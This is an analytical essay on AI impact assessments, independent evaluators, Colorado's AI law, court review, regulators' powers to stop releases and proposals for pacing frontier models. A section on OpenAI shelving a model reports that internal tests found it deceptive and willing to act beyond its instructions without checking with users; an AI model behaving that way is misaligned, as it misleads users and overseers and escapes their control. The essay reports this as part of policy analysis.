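METR's published disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against Gyges's view, but it was a mild test because both agreed that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows what either would do if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop using its best model.

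### Legal protection for outside researchers

Testing a company's defences can look like hacking. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest a "safe harbour", a promise in the contract that the developer won't take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Without this promise, an evaluator might avoid a useful test or soften a conclusion. The US government's cybersecurity agency recommends making similar promises to researchers who report software flaws.

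Such a contract protects only the people who sign it. Independent researchers who test a public model without an invitation may lose their accounts or face legal threats. Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed in 2024 that developers extend safe harbours to these researchers. Such protection is especially important for finding harms that a company has not invited anyone to look for.

Developers also worry that a court might order them to hand over an evaluator's findings. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. If assessments remain voluntary, a company that invites scrutiny may create evidence against itself while a more secretive competitor creates none, which is a good argument for applying the same duty to all developers. Charnock and colleagues also want contracts to preserve evaluators' rights to report serious dangers to the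 authorities, since a confidentiality clause could otherwise discourage such reports.

### Who has the means to evaluate

Most of the world's researchers are unlikely to be invited to work inside Anthropic or OpenAI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines what evaluators need besides an invitation from a developer, based on 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes.

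For each, they asked who decided what to test and how, and who controlled the computers, data, money and access to models. The answers gave four patterns:

- In extractive collaboration, local researchers supply data, language skills or some of the tasks for a test that others control.
- In dependent innovation, they design the test but need someone else's resources to run it.
- In constrained independence, they design and run it but have too little money or computing power to expand it or keep it going.
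- In execution without design, they run tests that others have designed. This appeared only in the joint exercises, where the EU's AI Office is an example.

Kenya's institute, the only African member of the network, began by labelling data. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, its researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, but the published records don't show them running any models. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Most of the network's members are from rich countries, so poverty alone can't explain this division of work.

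Adan and colleagues found that evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources were at most partly independent. The study is small and relies on published documents, so Kenya may be capable of more than the records show. The result also depends partly on how they classified funding. They counted a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource because the giver can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. They counted free credits from a technology company as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that standard, METR and Redwood were not fully independent at OpenAI either, since the company supplied the computing, transcripts and office.

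## What affected people learn and how they can take part

Suppose an assessor finds that the hiring tool rejects 90 of every 100 carers, compared with 70 of every 100 other applicants. A rejected carer can use this finding only if she knows that a tool scored her, that the tool was assessed, and that it rejects carers more often. If she still wants the job, she also has to learn this before the supermarket chain gives it to someone else.

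### How a finding could reach a rejected applicant

The carer first needs to be told that the chain uses the tool, because otherwise she has no reason to look for an assessment of it. She could then learn what the tool did in her case from an explanation of her rejection, and how it treats other people from a published assessment. She could use this information if the chain let her respond before it made its final decision.

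Each of these steps can be formally in place and still not help her. Applicants may not see a notice at the bottom of a careers page. "Your score was below our threshold" is an accurate explanation, but she won't learn from it that a three-year gap in her CV lowered the score. If the assessor compared only men and women, the published report won't cover carers.

Some organisations can wait for people's responses more easily than others. A benefits agency can warn someone that it plans to stop their payments next month and ask for objections, since nobody else is waiting for that person's money. An employer with 400 applicants for one job would have to keep the job open while hundreds of people replied. The employer could more easily show applicants what the software has extracted from their CVs before it scores them, so that they can correct a misread date or explain a gap.

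People who apply for visas or need medical care face other obstacles. Canada published its assessment of a visa-sorting tool, but applicants couldn't learn from it how the tool separated simple cases from complex ones. If software gives a patient low priority for a scan, the illness may get worse in the weeks it takes to get an explanation. That patient needs a doctor who knows about the rating and can overrule it the same day.

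### Meta's assessments of Myanmar and India

When no law requires publication, the company that commissioned an assessment decides what affected people can read. Facebook commissioned its 2018 assessment of Myanmar too late to prevent the worst of the violence, but it published the consultants' full report that November, so critics could see that it left out refugees.

For India, the company hired the law firm Foley Hoag, which finished its research in mid-2021. In January 2022, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and other groups wrote to the company, by then renamed Meta, to demand the full report. That July, Meta published only its own summary, a few pages long.

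The summary acknowledged that Meta's services could be connected to serious harms, such as incitement to violence. But it said that the lawyers had not examined accusations of bias in Meta's content moderation. This was a large omission, since the Wall Street Journal had reported in 2020 that a senior Facebook executive in India opposed applying the company's hate-speech rules to a politician from the governing party. Meta said it was studying the lawyers' recommendations but did not commit to carrying them out.

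Miranda Sissons, Meta's human rights director, told Reuters that security was one factor in how the company reports, citing UN guidelines against endangering people or revealing legitimate commercial secrets. These concerns are a good reason to remove witnesses' names, but they don't obviously justify withholding the law firm's own executive summary. Ratik Asokan, a campaigner who took part in the assessment, asked Meta to release at least that summary, and told Reuters that Meta's version looked like an attempt to "whitewash" the findings.

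Outsiders can't check whether Asokan is right, and the people who gave the lawyers evidence can't check how the lawyers used it. An independent reader with access to the full report could help, much as METR may now say whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions are justified.

### Five forms of participation

Companies and agencies can involve affected people in an assessment without giving them any control over it. The table lists five forms of participation, starting with the weakest.

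| Form | What affected people can do | What the organisation can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Send their views on a plan that someone else has written | Ignore them, unless a law requires an answer |
| Consultation | Answer an assessor's questions | Choose the questions and the people to ask |
| Paid panel | Study the evidence over several meetings and make recommendations | Reject the recommendations |
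| A seat in setting the scope | Help choose the groups, harms and measures | Outvote them, and decide what to do about the results |
| Veto | Stop the system or send it back for changes | Revise the plan, or appeal if the rules allow it |

Carers would gain most from helping to set the assessment's scope. A carer who comments on the finished report can point out that it leaves carers out, but the chain will have collected no data on them. If she had helped to plan the assessment, she could have asked the chain to collect that data from volunteers.

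Payment affects who can take part. Someone who would lose a day's wages to attend a meeting probably won't come for free, so an unpaid panel may consist mostly of retired people and campaign group staff. If the chain chooses and pays the panel, its members have some reason to please the chain, just as auditors have some reason to please the clients who pay them. The chain could reduce this problem by fixing the fee in advance and letting a carers' charity choose the members.

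European data protection law requires an organisation to seek the views of the people whose data it uses, or their representatives, but only "where appropriate". The organisation decides when this is appropriate, so it can often avoid consulting them at all.

Works councils, which represent employees in many German companies, have something close to a veto. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before it adopts guidelines for selecting staff, including guidelines drawn up with AI. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. But the council represents current employees, so its power may not protect job applicants. It might block a tool that would open jobs to outsiders, or accept one that rejects carers.

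### A workshop before access to NHS scans

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) sets out a design that combines several forms of participation. The institute wrote it for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a proposed collection of scans from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) that companies and academics could use to develop AI. A team that wanted the data would go through seven steps:

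1. The team describes its system, the people it will affect and what could go wrong.
2. A data access committee filters out unsuitable applications.
3. Participants in a workshop question and judge the team's list of harms and benefits, and may add to it.
4. The team writes the workshop's findings into the assessment.
5. The committee grants or refuses access, based on the risks and the team's plans for reducing them.
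6. The completed assessment goes online in a central place, probably the platform's website.
7. The team keeps revising the assessment, including after events such as a major redevelopment of the model.

The committee can refuse access because it controls scans that developers need, so the scheme doesn't depend on a new law. The institute therefore warns that other organisations can't simply copy this part of the design. For example, an employer that buys a finished hiring tool doesn't need approval from a comparable committee.

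The workshop takes place early, when a team can still change its plans. A participant might point out that the team's scans come mostly from city hospitals and that its model may work less well on older machines in rural areas. But only the committee can refuse the data, and the team itself writes up the criticism it received. A hospital might also use the product years later on patients nobody at the workshop considered.

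The institute acknowledged that such assessments were largely untested in the public sector. The NHS Transformation Directorate later described a trial of the design for national imaging collections, including a database of Covid-19 chest scans, which began in spring 2022 (NHS AI Lab, 2022). There is little public evidence of what followed, such as whether the committee refused anyone data or a workshop changed a product. The design shows how patients could take part in an assessment, but it is not yet clear how much difference they would make.

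### Colorado drops its impact assessments

Colorado abandoned compulsory AI impact assessments before any deployer had to complete one. The state's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required them for systems used in important decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Legislators delayed the start to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*.

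*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to limit state AI laws. The AI company xAI had also sued in April over the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department had moved to join the case, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington.

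| | 2024 law, which never took effect | 2026 law, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Every year, and within 90 days of a major change | None |
| If a deployer discovers discrimination | It tells the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report it |
| Notice that it uses such a tool | Normally given directly to the person | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | The main reasons and the system's role | The decision and the tool's role, within 30 days |
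| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Most job applicants could not have read the impact assessments that the repealed law required. Deployers or their contractors would have written them, and the attorney general could have demanded copies, but the law exempted those copies from public-records requests. The public would have seen only a general statement on the deployer's website. Applicants to a small firm might have had more access than applicants to a supermarket chain, because a business with fewer than 50 employees could have skipped its own assessment if, among other conditions, it let consumers see any comparable assessment it had received from the developer.

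The attorney general lost more, because a yearly analysis of possible discrimination could have shown where to investigate. The Colorado Privacy Act, an older law, still requires some companies to assess how they use personal data. But its definition of a consumer leaves out job applicants, so it doesn't fill this gap for the hiring tool.

Under the new law, a carer whom the chain rejects on 1 March may have to wait until 31 March to learn what part the tool played, and by then someone else may have the job. The chain has to describe the decision, but the law no longer expressly requires it to give the main reasons. The carer can ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of data it used, as far as the developer has told the chain.

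She can also ask a person to reconsider. Under the new law, the reviewer must have training, look at the original evidence, have the power to overrule the decision and not simply defer to the tool. But the chain has to offer a review only as far as this is "commercially reasonable". If the chain rejects 10,000 people a year, 5% of them ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 167 hours, or a month of one employee's time. A large chain would struggle to call that unreasonable. If everyone asked, the chain would need about two full-time reviewers and might have a better argument that the reviews were unreasonable.

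People who are refused medical care get much less. The law exempts most healthcare organisations from these duties except when they make decisions about jobs. They only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and an explanation if they use a tool to help decide who gets financial assistance. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as complying with the new law.

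In other sectors, the new law covers more than the 2024 law did. Goodwin notes that it drops an exemption for banks and applies to tools that play more than a trivial part in a decision, whereas the 2024 law applied only to those that were a "substantial factor". More people may therefore receive an explanation, even though fewer organisations have to look for discrimination.

California's rules, which also apply from January 2027, come closer to giving people a say before the decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business must either let people opt out of the automated process or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. People can also ask to see the tool's specific output. But the rules apply only if the tool substantially replaces human decision-making, and the opt-out and appeal rights have an exception for some hiring tools that don't unlawfully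 discriminate.

### What EPIC and the US Chamber of Commerce want

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules explaining these rights by 1 January 2027. In July, EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), which the children's advocacy group Fairplay also signed, called for deployers to assess the risks before using a tool, not just give notice. The groups argue that people can't correct an error without seeing the specific data behind a decision, and that later compliance can't restore a job or home that has gone to someone else.

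They also want affected people, not deployers, to decide what counts as an adverse outcome. That could be hard to administer, because a deployer may not know who is unhappy with a decision until that person complains. Their point about data is stronger. If the software wrongly records that an applicant left school at 14, a notice that the chain used "education data" won't help the applicant find the mistake.

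The US Chamber of Commerce, a large business federation, thinks the draft rules demand too much. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), it asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date the duties take effect. The draft would make deployers name every source of personal data, including data brokers that supplied their vendors. The Chamber says this may be impossible for companies with many suppliers, and wants the rules to require only categories of sources, such as "public records".

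The law requires disclosure of the "types, categories, and sources" of data, which can be read either way on whether deployers must name each source. The Chamber argues that the law wouldn't need to mention categories if deployers had to name every source, but one could equally reply that the word "sources" would be redundant if categories were enough. A person who learns only that an error came from a data broker doesn't know which broker to contact.

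The Chamber makes a better argument about how to tell whether a tool influenced a decision. The draft presumes that it did if the decision-maker looked at the tool's output and then made a decision consistent with it. But if a tool and a recruiter each independently rejected 70% of applicants, they would still agree about 58% of the time by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The employer can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information, and is in a much better position than the applicant to have kept that evidence.

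By late October, EPIC was calling the draft a positive step but warning that deployers could still use parts of it to avoid responsibility.

### Can individual rights reveal a harm to a group?

In *A relationship and not a thing*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) identify a mismatch that affects all of these rights. An AI model learns from data about many people, so its harms often fall on groups, while US law mostly offers remedies to individuals. The rejected carer, for example, has no data to correct, because she did spend three years out of work. A human reviewer might give her an interview without learning that the tool rejects 90% of carers.

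A carer can learn very little from her own rejection about whether the tool treats carers worse. Suppose a carers' charity considers it equally likely that the tool rejects 70% of everyone, including carers, or that it rejects 90% of carers. One carer's rejection raises the chance that the tool treats carers worse from 50% to only 56%. If the charity learns the results of 20 carers and 18 were rejected, the chance rises to 91%.

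To make that calculation, the charity would need the rejection rate for other applicants, which Colorado's law doesn't require the chain to reveal. It would also have to count more than just the people who came to complain, for example by following everyone who attended its job club in March, including those who got interviews.

If enough people used their individual rights together, they could provide some of the evidence. The draft rules would let people obtain their scores and the data behind them, so the charity could compare carers' scores with those of similar applicants. The Chamber objects that people could use the scores to work out how a company's model operates. That would help coaching companies, but the charity could not make its comparison if it received only categories of data.

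The attorney general could make the comparison by asking the chain for its compliance records, which the new law requires it to keep for at least three years. But the law doesn't require those records to show whether each applicant is a carer. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law in the 2026–27 financial year, based on an estimate that the department would need two-fifths of an extra full-time employee.

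Goodwin suggests that companies may test their tools anyway. The new law divides liability for discrimination between developer and deployer according to fault, and voids contract terms that shift one company's share to the other, so each has a reason to be able to show that it took care. Metcalf and colleagues describe an opposite incentive. A company that discovers a danger and does nothing may be liable for ignoring it, so it has a reason not to look. Both incentives seem plausible, and companies that expect good results are more likely to test. Compulsory assessments would also cover companies that expect bad results.

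Metcalf and colleagues think the public should be able to challenge both the developer's documents and the regulator's judgement of them, so that the regulator doesn't gradually adopt the companies' priorities. To do this, affected people need access to the assessments, which Colorado's 2024 law would have denied to most of them.

### Audits without the company's permission

Journalists, researchers and affected people can sometimes make these comparisons without the company's help. Researchers can send an employer matched pairs of CVs. Journalists can open test accounts or buy advertisements, and workers can pool their payslips to see whether an algorithm has cut their pay. The company doesn't control the timing, method or publication of such an audit, though it can block accounts or threaten legal action. The auditors may also find a disparity without learning its cause.

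In October 2016, reporters at the investigative newsroom ProPublica bought a Facebook advertisement aimed at people looking for a home. They used Facebook's menu to exclude users the company had classified as having an "affinity" with African Americans, Asian Americans or Hispanic people. US law bans racial discrimination in housing advertisements, but Facebook approved the advertisement within 15 minutes. The company later said it had improved its checks. In November 2017, the reporters submitted dozens of housing advertisements that excluded groups such as African Americans, Jews and Spanish speakers, and Facebook approved them all.

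Civil rights groups ran their own tests and sued Facebook. In a March 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postcode. A right to an explanation would probably never have exposed this targeting, because people don't receive a rejection when Facebook doesn't show them an ad. Colorado's new law also excludes advertising from the decisions it covers.

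The settlement restricted advertisers' choices, but Facebook's algorithm still decided which users in the target audience saw each advertisement. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job advertisements, gave them all the same target audience and measured who saw them. The audience was 85% women for supermarket cashier jobs and 90% men for lumber jobs. In 2022 Meta settled a case brought by the US Justice Department and agreed to change how it delivers housing advertisements and to have an outside reviewer check the results.

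## Who can act on a finding

The researchers who bought job advertisements on Facebook could not make the company change its algorithm. Assessors usually lack that power too. If an assessor finds that the hiring tool rejects 90 of every 100 carers, somebody else has to decide what to do about it.

| Who could act | What they can do about the hiring tool | What others must tell them | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
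| Managers | Change the cut-off or drop the tool | Whatever the assessor's contract requires | Set by the contract |
| Board | Overrule or replace the managers | Major risks, through a system the board must try to set up | Usually no fixed deadline |
| Regulator | Fine the company, and sometimes order changes or a ban | Some assessments and serious incidents | From 24 hours to 15 days for incidents under the main frontier AI laws |
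| Court | Award damages or order the company to stop | Evidence relevant to the case | After somebody sues |
| Buyer | Refuse the product or end the contract | Whatever the contract requires | Best before signing |
| Insurer | Refuse cover, exclude AI or charge more | Honest answers to its questions | Before the policy starts or renews |

### Managers and boards

Managers can act fastest, and EU law will sometimes require them to. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and, without undue delay, inform the provider and the authorities. This duty is due to apply from December 2027 and would cover private employers, including the supermarket chain that Article 27 leaves out. The chain would still be the first to judge whether it had such a reason. A written finding about carers would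 make the reason harder to deny, especially since most carers are women and the disparity could amount to indirect sex discrimination.

A board can overrule managers, but only if it hears about the problem. Blue Bell, an American ice cream maker, recalled all its products in 2015 after a listeria outbreak that killed three people. For years, its managers had received positive listeria tests, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors, because a board must try in good faith to set up a system that alerts it to the company's most critical risks.

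Preventing dangerous model behaviour is plausibly as critical to a frontier developer as preventing listeria is to an ice cream maker. But the Delaware rule protects shareholders, so a rejected job applicant can't use it. It also doesn't specify what directors must decide once they know about a risk.

Some boards have more specific powers. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the board's Safety and Security Committee could require safety measures, including halting a release. The committee depends heavily on what OpenAI's staff tell it, which is one reason for letting outside evaluators take serious findings directly to a board.

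### Buyers and insurers

A large customer can set conditions for buying an AI system and for continuing to use it. An April 2025 White House memo required US federal agencies to stop using a "high-impact" AI system if it failed to meet minimum practices, which include testing and an impact assessment. However, a senior official in the same agency can waive a requirement.

An insurer can't order the chain to drop the tool, though it could ask for an audit before agreeing to cover discrimination claims. If the chain lied about the results, the insurer might refuse to pay a later claim. Insurers may also respond to uncertainty by leaving the market. Since January 2026, Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. An insurer that excludes such harm has little financial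 reason to read an audit of the system.

### Mule deer in the Methow Valley

US environmental law shows how a government can assess a harm thoroughly and then allow it. In the 1980s a developer wanted to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington state. The US Forest Service studied several sizes of resort and recommended the second largest, with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers at a time.

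The valley was a winter range for the state's largest migratory deer herd. The Forest Service estimated that the herd might shrink by 15%. The state's game department thought the loss could exceed 50%, and the Forest Service summarised that view in its report. The report also listed ways to reduce the harm, but local government would have to carry out many of these, such as stricter zoning. Four organisations challenged the permit, and an appeals court ruled that the Forest Service had to develop the necessary protective measures before granting it.

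In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. The National Environmental Policy Act requires an agency to discuss protective measures in detail, but not to adopt them. The Court wrote that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." The Forest Service could lawfully have decided that skiing was worth the loss of "even 100 percent" of the herd.

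The justices still thought the assessment procedure was almost certain to affect an agency's decision, because the agency has to consider the harm and face public criticism of its plan. They also noted that other laws can impose a duty to act. The Endangered Species Act, for example, requires federal agencies to ensure that their projects are not likely to jeopardise a listed species, a protection the mule deer did not have.

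New York City's hiring law resembles the environmental Act in this respect, since an employer may publish a terrible impact ratio and keep using the tool. Discrimination law gives women the kind of substantive protection that the Endangered Species Act gives listed species. Carers often have no such protection as carers, so a court might be unable to help them even if it accepted the whole assessment.

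### How Seven County narrowed court review

Courts can at least reject an inadequate environmental assessment, though the Supreme Court made that less likely in 2025. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved the railway after writing an assessment of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court threw out the approval, partly because the Board had not sufficiently examined the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage.

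The Supreme Court reinstated the Board's position in an opinion by Justice Kavanaugh, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The opinion limits review in several ways:

- Judges must give an agency substantial deference when it decides how far an assessment should go and how much detail it needs.
- The agency need not assess the effects of separate projects, such as a new oil well at one end of a railway or a refinery at the other.
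- A flaw in the assessment doesn't necessarily invalidate the approval, unless there is reason to believe that the agency might have decided differently without it.

The law firm Hogan Lovells considers the Seven County decision a fundamental change in how courts review these assessments. Five justices joined the opinion, and three others agreed with the result for narrower reasons. Sean Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expects more projects to go ahead even when a court finds an error, because judges may send an assessment back for more work without suspending the project.

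The majority reasonably worried that opponents could hold up a useful project for years by always finding another effect the agency should have studied, even if the details would not have changed the decision. But the third limit creates a problem for anyone who wants to copy environmental law for AI. People challenging an assessment would have to give a court reason to think that a better one might have changed the decision, often without the data it would have produced. Carers, for example, would struggle to do this if the chain never recorded who was a carer.

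Courts have more power when the law limits the harm itself. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined people's personal data to flag a risk of welfare fraud. The judges held that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because it was not transparent enough, and a more careful assessment would not have fixed that violation.

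### Which regulators can stop a release

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all apply to frontier developers, but only the EU's law clearly lets a regulator take a general-purpose model off the market.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
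| Who receives incident reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay, which the code of practice sets at 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
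| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Express power to stop a release | No | No | Yes, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. A state attorney general could allege several violations, and bad publicity might cost the developer more than either fine. Still, a company with a valuable model ready to launch could easily afford California's fine.

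New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the state's law in June 2025, which prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

The EU's powers took effect in August 2026. According to a news report reposted by the office of US Congressman Ted Lieu, they allow the EU to inspect models due for release, restrict access to its market and fine providers. But the Act doesn't require a developer to wait for permission, so the Commission could stop a model before launch only if it learned of the danger and acted in time. A recall would achieve little if the developer had already published the model's weights.

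Even a model that runs only on the developer's computers may be hard to stop if the developer hasn't prepared to do so. Lieu supports a bill that would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models.

National authorities will be able to order the correction, withdrawal or recall of high-risk systems such as the hiring tool. The original text of the AI Act also sets maximum fines for breaking several duties, including the duty to suspend a dangerous system, but not for skipping the fundamental rights assessments in Article 27. Each member state therefore decides what penalty a city council could face for skipping one.

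A regulator can sometimes stop a system under an older and more general law. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The Commission said the chain's system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and Rite Aid had failed to test its accuracy before using it. But the ban came after staff had followed, searched or publicly accused innocent people.

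A proposed federal law would connect audits more directly to enforcement. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would require licensed auditors to check large frontier developers twice a year. A federal centre would receive the results and could refer problems to the Attorney General.

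### How OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, internal tests led OpenAI to cancel a major release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking with the user.

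OpenAI gave up something of value when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. But GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only a few weeks, so OpenAI still had a new product to offer. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

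The case is good evidence that self-assessment can work, at least when managers are willing to act on a bad result, but weaker evidence that the public can rely on self-assessment. OpenAI chose the tests and the standard for passing them, and no law required it to cancel the release. If its managers had decided to tolerate the same amount of deception, neither California nor New York would have had an express power to stop them. Cancelling a release also doesn't prevent a company's own staff from using the model.

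A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had reached a different decision about another model. In August it said it "cannot rule out" that the upcoming GPT-6 Astra had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It launched the model in September. The extra precautions may well have justified the launch, but OpenAI again decided for itself whether they were good enough.

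Anthropic, meanwhile, insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. The two companies had different models and safeguards, so both could have been right. A regulator with access to both could have compared them, but a customer had to rely mostly on what the companies said.

OpenAI has argued for firmer rules. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But its Frontier Governance Framework (2026) acknowledges that some of the company's internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. A company can relax such practices when they become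 expensive. California requires a large developer that materially changes its published safety framework to publish the new version within 30 days and explain why, but the state can't make the developer keep the old one.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly committee, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aeroplanes and proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. Qualified outsiders would test models above a certain threshold of computing power for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

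Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, extends this to the period before release. He proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

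The waiting period would start earlier than a rule triggered by release, so it would cover some of the internal use that existing laws largely leave to developers. If a company finished a much stronger model on 1 March, a 90-day wait would prevent the company from using it to help build its successor until 30 May. That would give evaluators more time than the two months testers took to discover some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities. Someone would still have to define "much stronger", and a developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

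David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Large developers can spread compliance costs over much more revenue. If the rules cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 20% for one with $100 million. Leading companies could also persuade the regulator to adopt their own safety methods as the standard, forcing competitors to copy them.

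A law can better answer Sacks's objection by exempting small developers. The main duties in New York's and Illinois's laws start at $500 million in annual revenue, and the same $20 million would be 4% of that. Government or pooled funding for evaluators, as in Anthropic's June framework, would also weaken the objection. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, but their support doesn't answer Sacks because they run the companies that would gain most from keeping new competitors out.

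An exemption doesn't solve the problem of who writes the tests. A regulator needs its own experts and has to listen to people who don't work for the largest developers. Capture is a real danger, but leaving every release decision to developers gives them the same control that a captured regulator would. The objection is therefore stronger against rules that write one company's methods into law than against a power to block a model that fails an independently chosen test.

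Under Amodei's plan, an American developer that had to wait 90 days would also lose up to 90 days of its lead over any foreign competitor that American law doesn't reach. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to combine action by the leading developers with monitoring and international collaboration, and to strengthen public bodies that evaluate models before deployment. It leaves the details of pacing for later proposals.

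### How an audit may count in court

California's SB 813 encourages audits by giving them some weight in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit "has been performed" to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the signed text on GovBuddy. A committee amendment added this rule in July 2026.

The wording refers to an audit that someone has performed, whether or not the developer passed it. A favourable audit could help a developer argue that it took reasonable care. If the auditor warned about the danger and the developer ignored the warning, the audit could instead help the injured person, provided they obtained the report. Under the law, failing to meet one of these standards doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

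An earlier version of the bill might have protected developers much more. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a legal presumption that could have shielded developers of certified models unless an injured person rebutted it. Under the final text, a judge or jury can decide how much weight to give an audit.

American courts already treat industry practice in much the same way. In 1928 two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Their crews had missed the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) an appeals court still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

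Whether legal credit for audits makes people safer depends on what the auditor requires. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of causing an accident that would cost it $500 million in damages, so its expected liability is $10 million. Safety work costing $3 million would halve the risk and save the developer $5 million on average, so the work pays for itself.

Now suppose a favourable audit makes injured people half as likely to win. The developer's expected bill falls to $5 million, and the same safety work would save it only $2.5 million, less than the work costs. The developer would skip the work, even though it would prevent $5 million of harm on average. But if the auditor refuses a favourable conclusion until the developer has done the work, spending $3 million saves the developer $7.5 million in total, so it has a stronger incentive than before.

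Legal credit is therefore useful when the standard is demanding and the auditor is independent. With a lax standard, it rewards companies merely for being audited and may discourage precautions that the standard omits. California has not yet decided which standards will count, so SB 813's effect is not yet known. The words "not conclusive" at least allow a court to disregard a poor audit.

### Protection for whistleblowers

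Regulators and courts can do little about a finding that stays inside a company, and employees who reveal it often take a risk. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the terms.

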